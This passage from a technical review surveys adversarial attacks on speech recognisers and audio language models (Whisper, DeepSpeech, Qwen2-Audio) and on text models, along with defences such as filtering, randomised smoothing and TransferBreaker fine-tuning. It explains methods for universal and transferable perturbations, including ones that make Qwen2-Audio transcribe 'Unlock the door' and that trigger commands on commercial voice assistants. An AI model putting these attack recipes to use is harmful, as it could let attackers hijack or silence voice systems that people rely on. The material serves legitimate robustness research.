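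Cheng and colleagues considered the ordinary untargeted goal, which needs only one changed output word, too trivial to pursue. They report that HotFlip reached it for 98.8% of translations and 76.24% of summaries by changing a single input word. But a good translator should usually change its translation when a word in the original changes, so these rates don't show that the models made mistakes.

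Some researchers conclude that sequence models are more robust than image classifiers because their input is discrete and their output has almost unlimited possibilities. Whisper also has an enormous number of possible outputs, yet faint noise ruins its transcripts, so the results on Whisper support only the first reason.

### A changed word can change the right answer

Quiet noise doesn't change what a speaker said, so the human transcript remains correct. For text, let $y(x)$ be the right answer to the original input and $y(x')$ the right answer to the altered one. The attack lowers

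$$P(y(x) \mid x'),$$

but the model is wrong only if its output differs from $y(x')$. If an attacker changes "The cat is asleep" to "The dog is asleep", a perfect translator gives the old translation almost no probability. The loss is then very high, and the translator has made no mistake.

Some of Seq2Sick's examples have this problem. One attack turned "A child is splashing in the water" into "A children is unionists in the water". The German output changed from one child to several, which is a reasonable response to the new sentence. Seq2Sick reports that only 2.2% of 500 altered news sentences changed sentiment, as evidence that its attacks preserve meaning. But a sentence can keep its sentiment while its subject changes completely, so this is weak evidence that the old summary or translation is still correct.

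Guo and colleagues point out that inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with a single edit, yet one of their own successful attacks may also have changed the right answer. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. The first statement was that pesticide concentrations shouldn't exceed official limits where these are available. The second was that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, and the model correctly labeled this a contradiction. When the attack replaced "no" with "varying", the model labeled the second statement as following from the first, which is defensible. The penalty on changes in meaning discourages such swaps but doesn't rule them out.

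Strict rules about preserving meaning greatly reduce the changes a text attacker can make. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words in film reviews, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Guo and colleagues achieved much higher success rates. They attacked different models and allowed more changes, but their weaker restriction on meaning probably also accounts for part of the gap.

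Misspellings avoid much of this difficulty because readers can usually recover the intended word. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' character-level test, people classified the original news articles with a median accuracy of 87.49% and the altered versions with 85.71%. Text attacks need this kind of evidence, which corresponds to having volunteers transcribe attacked audio.

### Recent attacks on language models

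Besides GPT-2, Chan and colleagues tested their version of HotFlip on larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. As a control, they put random tokens at the positions the attack had changed. The table gives the average loss per token and the output change, which is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and altered texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack tried to change either 5% or 30% of the tokens.

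| Model | Tokens attacked | Loss, HotFlip | Loss, random | Output change, HotFlip | Output change, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5% | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | 30% | 11.03 | 8.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | 5% | 4.89 | 4.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 XL | 30% | 10.34 | 8.29 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30% | 9.80 | 8.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

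HotFlip did more damage than random replacement on all six models, but it changed the output by only 0.03 to 0.08 more. PGD's advantage over white noise on Whisper was far larger, although the measures aren't comparable. One would still expect a smaller advantage in text, because a single random word is already a serious disruption, while random changes to audio samples largely cancel out.

The losses should be interpreted with caution because Chan and colleagues appear to measure them on the altered text, not on a fixed reference answer. A good language model gives any out-of-place word a low probability, so the loss rises at the swapped tokens even if the model's other predictions are unaffected. A changed continuation isn't necessarily wrong either. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of GPT-2's input words with dictionary synonyms, the output change was still 0.42.

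Errors are easier to identify on multiple-choice questions because each question has a definite right answer. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search for altered versions of questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. The goal is to make one of three models (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B) answer incorrectly while the others still answer correctly. Requiring the others to stay correct also partly checks that an edit has preserved the question's meaning, since an edit that changed the right answer would probably change their answers too.

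Gradient-guided swaps also tend to produce nonsense, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). Replacements suggested by a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, give more readable text and can still fool the attacked model. But readable text may differ in meaning from the original, as when "The dog is asleep" replaces the sentence about the cat.

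Text attacks can do about as well as image attacks when success doesn't depend on the right answer. In their study of repetitive output, Zhang and colleagues compared altered images with prompts found by GCG, a gradient-guided token search related to HotFlip. The prompts caused loops in 96% of InstructBLIP's answers, 100% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's and 76% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's, compared with 92%, 100% and 88% for the images. All these rates are multiples of 4%, so each may come from only 25 answers, too few for the small differences to mean much. The attack only had to make the model repeat itself, so the prompts didn't need to preserve the meaning of a question.

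### Speech converted into discrete units

Some speech models also use discrete tokens internally. A quantiser replaces each of the encoder's vectors with an entry from a fixed list. The attacker can still change the waveform by tiny amounts, but the quantiser interrupts the gradient.

Suppose the quantiser rounds a number to the nearest integer. Encoder values of 0.8 and 0.6 both become 1, but 0.49 becomes 0. The gradient is zero on either side of the boundary at 0.5 and undefined at the boundary, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to move the value.

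A common workaround is the straight-through estimator, which runs the quantiser as normal in the forward pass but assumes in the backward pass that the quantiser leaves its input unchanged. *WaveGuard* (2021) reports that this was enough to attack a recogniser through a step that rounds the waveform, with only a small perturbation. It failed for two transformations that reconstruct speech from a compact description, so the attacker needed differentiable versions of them.

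The estimator may also mislead the attacker when the quantiser chooses from a list of learned vectors, because the estimator ignores how the quantiser makes that choice. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) proposes SoftVQ-PGD, which replaces the hard choice with a differentiable approximation during the attack. This is similar to blending text tokens, but the attacker ends up with an ordinary waveform, so they don't have to convert a blend back into words.

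The attacker can also avoid the quantiser by moving the vectors before they reach it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares four versions of this encoder attack, which measure the distance between clean and altered vectors before or after quantisation. All four use the straight-through estimator, so the gradient carries the same information. In nearly all cases, the attack works best when it measures both vectors before quantisation, probably because the search uses the loss to decide which perturbation to keep. In the rounding example, moving from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as progress before quantisation but not after it.

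Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to speech in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*. Their encoder attack changed 99.88% of the discrete units produced by the speech tokeniser S3Tokenizer, while random noise with the same energy changed 56.12%. Quantisation therefore offers little protection when an attacker targets the vectors it takes as input.

Changing the units doesn't always change the transcribed words, however. In the same set of experiments, the attack raised the word error rate of a recogniser based on HuBERT, another speech encoder, to 192.84%, while the rate under matched random noise was only 9.83%. The comparison is indirect because the units and the word errors come from different models. Still, random noise may often replace a unit with one that represents nearly the same sound, while the attack pushes the vectors far enough to change the transcript.

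## Do the perturbations work on other recordings, other models and in a room?

An attack is usually strongest when the attacker computes a perturbation for one recording and gives the altered file directly to the model that supplied the gradients. In practice, the victim may say something else, the attacker may not have the model, or the sound may have to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone. Researchers often use "transfer" for all three cases, but a perturbation can work in one and fail in another. For example, the muting clips made by Raina and colleagues worked on thousands of new recordings, but that doesn't show whether a clip made for one recogniser would mute another.

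### One perturbation for many recordings

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, made a universal perturbation for DeepSpeech from 5,000 recordings of English speech. They start with a perturbation $v$ of zero, add it to the first recording, and compare the transcript with the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording, $C(x_i)$. If fewer than half of the characters have changed, they look for an extra perturbation $r$ that minimises

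$$c\,\lVert r \rVert_2^2 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}}(x_i + v + r, \, C(x_i)).$$

The first term keeps the addition small, and the second pushes the recogniser's output away from its transcript of the clean recording. Once signed gradient steps have changed half of the characters, the algorithm adds $r$ to $v$, clips the result to the limit and moves on to the next recording. It repeats this over the collection until $v$ works on a large enough share of a validation set.

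The perturbation worked almost as well on new recordings as on those used to train it. With a peak about 32 dB below that of the speech, it changed more than half of the characters in the transcripts of 89.52% of the training recordings and 89.06% of unseen ones. Random noise with the same peak limit did much less damage.

DeepSpeech, however, doesn't generate text token by token as autoregressive recognisers do. The best-known universal attacks on autoregressive recognisers target a single decision, such as when to stop or which language to write in. Wong and Shen describe most other strong attacks on Whisper as specific to one recording.

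Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) showed in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* that a universal perturbation can also control a whole sentence. In their targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio, they make a synthetic recording of a command and compute the encoder's vectors for it. They then adjust one perturbation over many LibriSpeech recordings so that adding it to any speech makes the encoder's vectors point in the same directions as those for the command.

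With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.02, the perturbation for "Unlock the door" produced exactly that text for 94.5% of recordings from a harder part of LibriSpeech. The rate was 97.7% on English speech with several accents and 85.5% on one-second keywords. Random noise with the same limit never produced a target. Ziv and colleagues tested only sound files on this one model, so the results cover new recordings and speakers but not other models or playback in a room.

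### Why some models share a weakness

An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the loss on the surrogate and on the target. A signed step of size $\alpha$ computed on the surrogate changes the target's loss by approximately

$$\alpha \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i}) \, g_{T,i}.$$

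Changing a sample helps the attacker only if the two gradients have the same sign there. In the earlier example with 160,000 audio samples, each change in the right direction added 0.00001 to the loss, for a total of 1.6. If the surrogate gives the right direction for only 55% of the samples, most of the changes cancel and the loss rises by 0.16. That is a tenth of the white-box effect but about 40 times the typical effect of random noise.

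Neekhara and colleagues tested the perturbations they had made for DeepSpeech on a recogniser based on WaveNet, which has a different architecture. Their attack is untargeted, and the table shows the share of unseen recordings for which more than half of the characters in the transcript changed.

| Perturbation's peak relative to speech | DeepSpeech | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72.49% | 26.97% |
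| −36 dB | 80.47% | 31.18% |
| −32 dB | 89.06% | 42.05% |
| −30 dB | 88.24% | 63.28% |

Between the last two rows, the rate stops rising on DeepSpeech but rises by 21 points on WaveNet, so some of the effect on WaveNet may come from loudness alone. Testing WaveNet with random noise would settle this, but Neekhara and colleagues report that control only for DeepSpeech.

Fang and colleagues suggest that transfer is weak because a perturbation fits its surrogate model's particular features too closely, and because speech recognisers differ more in design than image classifiers do. When they ran Carlini and Wagner's method against four commercial services, it produced none of the ten chosen commands on any service. This was a targeted test, so the services may still have transcribed the audio incorrectly. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) also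 notes that audio attacks mostly fail to transfer.

Sharing an architecture isn't enough for a perturbation to transfer between models, according to earlier work that Fang and colleagues cite. Two recognisers with the same design can still have very different weights, and their gradients may differ in sign over most of the audio. Perturbations are more likely to transfer to a fine-tuned copy, because its training starts from the public model's weights and often changes them only a little. If the gradients have the same sign on 95% of the samples, the loss in the example rises by 1.44, nearly the full white-box amount. This would explain why perturbations that Nafez and colleagues made on public models ruined the transcripts of privately retrained versions.

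Ziv and colleagues similarly argue that many developers of language models that accept sound reuse an open encoder such as Whisper's, so an attacker can study the encoder without having the rest of the system. This worry is reasonable, but a developer who trains the encoder further changes how it responds to a perturbation. Hussain and colleagues found weak transfer between multimodal models, but their perturbations barely worked on the models they came from, so this result doesn't settle whether such attacks transfer.

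Gao and colleagues tested how well untargeted attacks using momentum, variance tuning and SAGO transfer between recognisers. They alter the speech using a recogniser whose weights they have, then try it on another that they treat as a black box. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) aims to improve transfer by using low-level sound features from general speech models, because different recognisers are more likely to share these features.

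### Commercial recognisers without a single query

Fang and colleagues' ZQ-Attack had much better results on commercial systems, but it is targeted and starts from a recording of the target command. The attacker adds a synthetic recording of a command, such as "open the door", to a song. A search finds the position and the lowest volume at which four open surrogate recognisers all transcribe the command. The attacker then refines this starting perturbation on the surrogates in random order. The update on each surrogate averages the gradients at the starting perturbation and at the versions already refined on earlier surrogates.

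ZQ-Attack succeeded for all ten commands on the services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average SNR of 21.91 dB. It also succeeded for all ten on 16 open recognisers. The average success rate rose with the number of surrogates, from 81.25% with one to 98.75% with two and 100% with four.

Fang and colleagues counted a command as successful if at least one of its altered songs produced the exact text, so these rates don't mean that every altered song worked. In the over-the-air test, they made ten versions for each command and played each version up to three times to Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Every command worked at least once, but on average only 6.6 of the ten versions did.

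The command is also still partly audible. Listeners with headphones reported background speech in 46.32% of the altered songs and recognised 22.63% of the commands after a second hearing. Fang and colleagues found signs that better recognisers were easier to attack, which makes sense if those recognisers are better at picking out quiet speech. An untargeted perturbation contains no hidden sentence for another model to recognise, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence of how well such a perturbation would transfer.

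Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDDoS*, come closer to testing an untargeted attack. They compute universal perturbations on a local recogniser and a feature extractor, also without queries. Their method is targeted, because it adds features of a chosen category that they expect other models to recognise. But they report word error rate, which measures damage to the transcript regardless of its content, and it was 83.26% on Tencent's service. They also report an attack success rate of 53.25%.

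They say their method beats ordinary universal perturbations by up to 61.56% in word error rate. If that means percentage points on the Tencent test, ordinary perturbations reached a word error rate of only about 22% there. They also attacked services from Alibaba and Baidu, and the voice assistants of Apple, Google and iFlytek.

### Playing noise to Qwen2-Audio

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* tests one untargeted encoder attack both on sound files and in a room. The researchers optimised a single noise on 100 four-second LibriSpeech clips. At each step, they left a random half of the numbers in the encoder's output out of the loss, so that the optimisation couldn't rely on only a few of them.

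They then asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe 2,000 clips with the noise added. Their word error rate compares each transcript with the model's own transcript of the clean clip. They also measured perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x + \delta)\right),$$

where $t$ is the text that the model wrote. It is 1 when the model is certain of every token and 2 when every token has a probability of one half. An attack counted as a success if the perplexity exceeded that of 99% of the clean transcripts.

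| Noise | Limit | WER | Perplexity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 21% | 1.25 | 5.65% |
| Optimised | 0.01 | 28% | 1.81 | 15.45% |
| Random | 0.1 | 21% | 1.35 | 17.15% |
| Optimised | 0.1 | 55% | 10.26 | 62.75% |

The word error rate for random noise is the same at both limits, so most of it probably isn't due to the noise and may come from how the replies are worded. For one clip, the model wrote "Transcript: 'Lectures.'" without noise and "Lectures." with random noise, which counts as a missing word. Compared with random noise, the optimised noise adds 7 points at the lower limit and 34 points at the higher one. The higher limit allows loud noise. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, noise that stays at this limit has as much energy as the speech.

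Perplexity is a poor measure of success here because it depends on the probability the model assigns to its transcript, not on whether the transcript is correct. An attack that produced a fluent but wrong transcript with high probability would count as a failure.

Ziv and colleagues' targeted perturbation seems to do more damage to the same model with a limit one-fifth as large. If 94.5% of the outputs read "Unlock the door", the word error rate must be close to 100%. Ziv and colleagues used more training speech and 30,000 steps instead of 5,000, so the comparison isn't even. But the result fits the earlier evidence that steering a model towards one wrong text can cause more word errors than moving it away from the right one.

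Playing the noise in a room alters it before it reaches the model. Loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies, walls add echoes, and the attacker can't line up the noise exactly with the speech. The researchers prepared for this by randomly shifting the noise in time, adding more noise and removing bands of frequencies during optimisation.

They played the optimised noise from a laptop along with 25 LibriSpeech clips, recorded the mixture on an iPhone, and had Qwen2-Audio transcribe each recording four times. The average perplexity was about 1 without noise, 2.99 with random noise and 14.08 with the optimised noise. In one case, the model transcribed "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" as "Peter, look at the front of this dino". When they instructed the model to ignore background noise, the perplexity under attack fell only to 12. They don't give a word error rate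 for the room recordings or say how far apart the devices were.

In the targeted version of the attack, a sound designed to make the model write "Hey Qwen" never worked through the air without the simulated distortions. It worked 70% of the time with simulated time shifts and missing frequency bands, and every time with simulated noise as well.

The researchers tried countermeasures only on this targeted sound. Every change of sample rate they tested stopped the version recorded in the room. Noise reduction at full strength also stopped it, but weaker settings had no effect. Passing the sound through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped the recorded version at every setting. The original file, however, still worked after a 20% change of sample rate, and 70% of the time after noise reduction at full strength.

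These results may not carry over to the untargeted attack. Żelasko and colleagues' vocoder, for example, removed the attacker's phrase but left nearly half the words wrong. The researchers also expect attackers to adapt. Including time shifts in the optimisation let the attack survive them.

### Noise for words that nobody has said yet

Live speech leaves no time to compute a perturbation for each sentence before the speaker has finished it. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2022) instead trained a network to predict noise that would raise DeepSpeech's loss on whatever the speaker said next. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of noise to play half a second later. It only has to find noise that would disrupt many possible continuations, so it doesn't need to guess the next words.

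The network takes 0.014 seconds to compute each piece of noise. The table gives DeepSpeech's word error rate on LibriSpeech when the noise is limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude.

| Noise | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Random | 12.8% |
| PGD on past speech, applied to later speech | 20.5% |
| Predicted | 80.2% |
| PGD with the whole recording in advance | 100.9% |

PGD took more than three seconds to process two seconds of speech, so it could not reach even the 20.5% live. The predicted noise depends strongly on the speaker's words. When Chiquier and colleagues played noise that the network had made for someone else's speech, the error rate fell to 35.0%. They consider constantly changing noise an advantage because an eavesdropper could learn a fixed universal sound and subtract it.

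The noise also had some effect on Wav2Vec2, a recogniser that wasn't used in training. Its error rate rose from 3.8% to 28.0%, but only to 3.9% with random noise of the same size. Neither recogniser generates text token by token, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on Whisper, which does.

The average error rate may understate the privacy protection, because common words such as "the" and "they" were the hardest to disrupt and longer words were generally easier. However, the first two and a half seconds of speech are unprotected, because the network needs time to listen and respond. Chiquier and colleagues also recorded a person speaking in two real rooms, but they report only example transcripts, not an error rate.

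### Distance, compression and newer systems

Fang and colleagues placed their loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office. In open space, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so the same loudspeaker would be about 20 dB quieter at one metre. Someone trying to spoil dictation across a café would have to play the noise much louder, which other people would be more likely to notice. Echoes also change with distance.

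Phone and video calls usually compress sound and may filter out noise. The Qwen2-Audio study shows that compression can defeat a targeted sound, but it doesn't test the untargeted one. Not all processing has the same effect. When Fang and colleagues reduced the sampling rate of their altered songs to 10,000 samples per second and then restored it, an average of 9.5 of the ten commands still worked on the commercial services.

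Liao and colleagues found that their attack transferred between Whisper models and to recognisers trained with CTC, but they say they have not tested it on commercial services, live recognisers or larger multilingual models. Results on commercial services can also go out of date. When Fang and colleagues reran KENKU, an older attack, it produced eight of the ten commands on Tencent's service and none on Alibaba's. They suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser since the original tests.

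## Which defences limit the damage?

Compression and noise reduction stopped some adversarial sounds from working when researchers played them in a room, but in most of those tests the attacker hadn't prepared for the filter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and includes it in the search for an adversarial sound, so that every gradient step accounts for it. A defence that works only against unprepared attackers may fail once they learn about it, so results against adaptive attacks matter most.

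### Filters and denoisers

Żelasko and colleagues tested a vocoder that rebuilds the waveform before recognition, and found that it protected much less when the attacker accounted for it. They put it in front of a DeepSpeech 2 model that they had trained on noisy speech, and ran seven steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01. The word error rate was about 17% on clean speech, 32.1% when the attacker ignored the vocoder, and 76.7% when the attacker computed gradients through it.

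A longer targeted attack through the vocoder gave an error rate of 97.6% against the true words and 93.0% against the attacker's sentence, so the vocoder still blocked the attacker's sentence but did almost nothing to protect the true words.

The number of attack steps also matters. Joshi and colleagues trained a denoiser to turn attacked recordings back into clean ones, then attacked the denoiser and recogniser together. With seven steps of PGD at a limit of 0.01, the denoiser lowered the error rate from 63.63% to 40.61%. With 500 steps, it lowered the rate only from 97.81% to 94.05%.

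A diffusion purifier adds noise to a recording and then uses a generative model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that weak processing may leave the perturbation working, while strong processing may distort the evidence a fake-speech detector needs. Speech recognition has the same problem. Nafez and colleagues tried a purifier and an ordinary speech denoiser, CleanUNet, in front of a fine-tuned Whisper medium. On attacked Portuguese recordings, the error rate was 83.6% with no filter, 62.5% with CleanUNet and 54.4% with the purifier. But the purifier raised the error rate on clean recordings from 12.5% to 29.4%. The perturbations were computed without accounting for either filter, so an adaptive attack would probably do more damage.

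Wong and Shen suggest defending Whisper against muting clips with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Gradients are easy to compute through such a filter, so an attacker could optimise the clip with the filter in place. The defence would then work only if low frequencies alone were not enough to mute the model.

### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every audio sample and transcribes the result. The defender repeats this with fresh noise and combines the transcripts into one.

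The noise added by the defender is much louder than the perturbation. In a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation 35 dB quieter than the recording has an amplitude of about 0.0018, while noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ is about 11 times as large. The noise largely hides the exact shape of the perturbation, which the attack relies on. However, the model then has to understand noisy speech.

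An image classifier can label many noisy copies of an image and take a majority vote, but this doesn't work for whole transcripts. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. They therefore used ROVER, an older method for combining the output of several recognisers, which aligns the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. For example, "stop the cart", "shop the car" and "stop a car" combine into "stop the car", which none of the three copies produced.

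Voting reduced errors less than training on noisy speech did. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and no attack, DeepSpeech 2 had an error rate of 63% from a single noisy copy and 50% from a vote over 16 copies. After one extra round of training on noisy speech, the rates were 16% and 12%. Under PGD at 35 dB, the retrained model's error rate was 35% with one copy and 34% with 16. Voting therefore recovers some accuracy without an attack but adds almost no protection against one, and it takes 16 times as many passes through the recogniser.

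These attacks were adaptive. Random noise makes each gradient unreliable, so the attacker averaged the gradients from 16 noisy copies at every step. Without the averaging, the error rate at 35 dB was 29% instead of 34%. The error rate at the same level was 63% with no defence and 59% with MP3 compression.

Olivier and Raj later tried smoothing on Whisper base, without retraining it. The table gives word error rates.

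| Added noise | Clean speech | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| $\sigma = 0.02$ | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| $\sigma = 0.03$ | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The smaller amount of noise is better in every column. It removes more than half of the errors at 35 dB, but it nearly triples the errors on clean speech. Smoothing every recording raises the error rate by 6.2 points on clean recordings and cuts it by 54.7 points on attacked ones, so the average error rate falls only if more than about one recording in ten is attacked. Few services face that many attacks, although the operator of a moderation filter may care more about errors on the few attacked recordings than about the average error rate.

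Olivier and Raj don't say how many transcripts they combined or whether PGD averaged its gradients over the noise. If it didn't, the 35.6% figure makes the defence look better than it is. The 2021 results suggest the difference would be a few points, though they come from a different recogniser.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Smoothing is unusual among these defences because it comes with a proof. Suppose that, with random noise added, the transcript of a recording stays within a word error rate of $k$ from some sentence $s$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Olivier and Raj prove that this still holds more than half of the time after an attacker adds any perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

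$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The guarantee is that a single noisy transcript stays close to $s$ more than half of the time. The defender chooses $s$, which can itself be wrong. The guarantee also allows some errors. If $k$ is 10% and the sentence has 20 words, one word can change, and that word could be "not". Because the guarantee applies to a single transcript, it doesn't directly cover the result of a ROVER vote.

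The radius is also very small. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.047. A ten-second recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 has an $L_2$ norm of 40, so the guarantee covers perturbations at signal-to-noise ratios of about 59 dB and above. A perturbation at 35 dB has a norm of 0.71, which is 15 times too large. Increasing $p$ to 0.9999 only raises $R$ to 0.074. By this arithmetic, Olivier and Raj's $L_2$ attack on Whisper is far too loud for the guarantee to cover, although they write that it is covered and the type of limit does match. The 35.6% is an experimental result, and a better attack could overturn it.

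The proof doesn't cover a muting clip either, because putting the clip before a recording shifts all the speech later, which is a huge change when measured sample by sample. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that smoothing certifies robustness only in the space where the noise is added, so adding noise to a spectrogram gives a different guarantee from adding it to the waveform.

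Computing the certificate for a large recogniser is impractical because the defender has to estimate $p$ from tens of thousands of noisy transcripts for each recording. Olivier and Raj considered this infeasible even for the older models they used.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of the recording. For each training example, the developer runs an attack on the current model and then trains the model to give the correct text anyway:

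$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. There is no separate filter to get around, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished model is already adaptive, as long as the gradients remain informative.

Adversarial training is slow because it has to search for a damaging perturbation before each weight update. In Nafez and colleagues' experiments, this search took ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per training example. One pass through 30 hours of audio with Whisper medium took 2.91 hours on a consumer graphics card, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Longer outputs require more computation at each step, because the decoder has to process the whole reference transcript each time.

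Long outputs also make the task harder, because a defence for Whisper has to protect every token, not just one decision per input as in image classification. Nafez and colleagues argue that trying to resist every possible perturbation at every position constrains the model too much. Teacher forcing adds another difficulty, since it gives the decoder little training in recovering from its own mistakes.

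Joshi and colleagues found a less demanding form of adversarial training for their recogniser, which isn't autoregressive. They kept its weights fixed and adversarially fine-tuned only the denoiser in front of it. Under the 500-step adaptive attack that had defeated the original denoiser, the error rate was 25.40%, compared with 68.84% when they fine-tuned only the recogniser. The error rate on clean speech was slightly higher, at 5.70% instead of 4.53%. But the attack pushed the output towards chosen sentences, and one that directly lowered the likelihood of the reference transcript might have done more damage. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, which allows loud noise, the error rate rose to 82.84%.

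### Protecting private copies of a public model

Nafez and colleagues designed TransferBreaker to protect private copies from an attacker who has only the public model. They tested it with Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, wav2vec2 and MMS, in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of training speech per language. The attack ran for 50 steps on the public model, with an SNR of at least 27 dB, and raised the private copies' average error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%.

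Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on private data, using speech from the Polish parliament. Increasing the data from 30 hours to up to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%.

The first part of TransferBreaker is training on the perturbations such an attacker would use. The developer attacks the fixed public model, rather than the copy as it changes, and trains the copy to transcribe those recordings correctly. The copy then has to resist only the directions in which the public model is weak. On Polish with Whisper medium, this step alone gave an error rate of 22.4% under attack, compared with 44.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 41.5% when the standard training ran twice as long.

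The second part keeps the copy's internal vectors for an attacked recording close to the public model's vectors for the clean one. It adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the encoder outputs of the copy and the public model, and $d$ is the number of entries. The public model's weights stay frozen. If both sides of the difference could change, training could reduce the penalty to zero by making all the vectors identical, which would be useless for recognising speech.

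The third part prepares for an attacker who has a model closer to the private copy. It builds perturbations from the gradients of both models, $g_b$ from the public one and $g_t$ from the copy, and at each step follows

$$(1-w)\,\frac{g_b}{\lVert g_b \rVert_1} + w\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}.$$

Over ten steps, $w$ rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so the perturbation starts as an attack on the public model and gradually adapts to the copy. Each training batch uses either these mixed perturbations or those made on the public model alone, chosen at random. Using both for every batch nearly doubled the training time and improved the error rate under attack by only 0.4 points.

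With all three parts, the average error rate under attack fell to 27.8%. The next table lists the two Whisper models separately from wav2vec2 and MMS, which label slices of audio instead of generating text token by token. Each figure is an average over two models and three languages.

| Training | Whisper, clean | Whisper, attacked | wav2vec2 and MMS, clean | wav2vec2 and MMS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
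| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 88.4% | 17.1% | 96.7% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 18.3% | 45.9% | 22.3% | 39.7% |
| TransferBreaker | 17.4% | 26.8% | 20.5% | 28.9% |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning helps the Whisper models less than the other two, which fits the argument that token-by-token output is harder to protect. TransferBreaker closes that gap. Without a defence, Whisper tends to add repeated or unrelated text, while the other two mostly lose, replace or break up words, as when the Polish "zbiory byty obfite" becomes "z biory ble o bfte".

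Across all four models, TransferBreaker raises the error rate on clean recordings from 16.4% to 18.9%. By the same calculation as for smoothing, it lowers the average error rate if more than about one recording in 27 is under attack. On telephone-quality audio, the defended Whisper medium even had a slightly lower error rate than the ordinary copy, 15.6% instead of 17.8%. Training the defence on only about 2.5 hours of Finnish speech was enough to lower Whisper medium's error rate under attack from 96.3% to 26.0%.

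An attacker with only the public model can do more damage than the 27.8%. Nafez and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that randomly shifts, stretches or filters the audio at each step. It raised errors by a further 1.4 to 3.2 points in all six combinations of model and language where they compared the two versions.

### An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker

The adaptive attacker can't see the private model but knows how the organisation trained it. This attacker applies TransferBreaker to the public model, using other speech in the same language, and computes perturbations on the resulting model. These perturbations cause an average error rate of 43.1% over three models in Polish and Portuguese. Perturbations computed on the public model itself cause 24.0% on the same models, so knowing the defence raises the error rate by about 19 percentage points.

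Without the mixed gradients, the defence does much worse against the adaptive attacker. On Polish with Whisper medium, a copy trained only on attacks against the public model had an error rate of 57.6%, compared with 44.1% for the full method. Against the simpler attacker, the full method had a slightly higher error rate, at 24.2% compared with 22.4%.

Nafez and colleagues also tested attackers who know more. The table gives TransferBreaker's word error rates for two of the models.

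| What the attacker has | Whisper medium, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec2, Polish | wav2vec2, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
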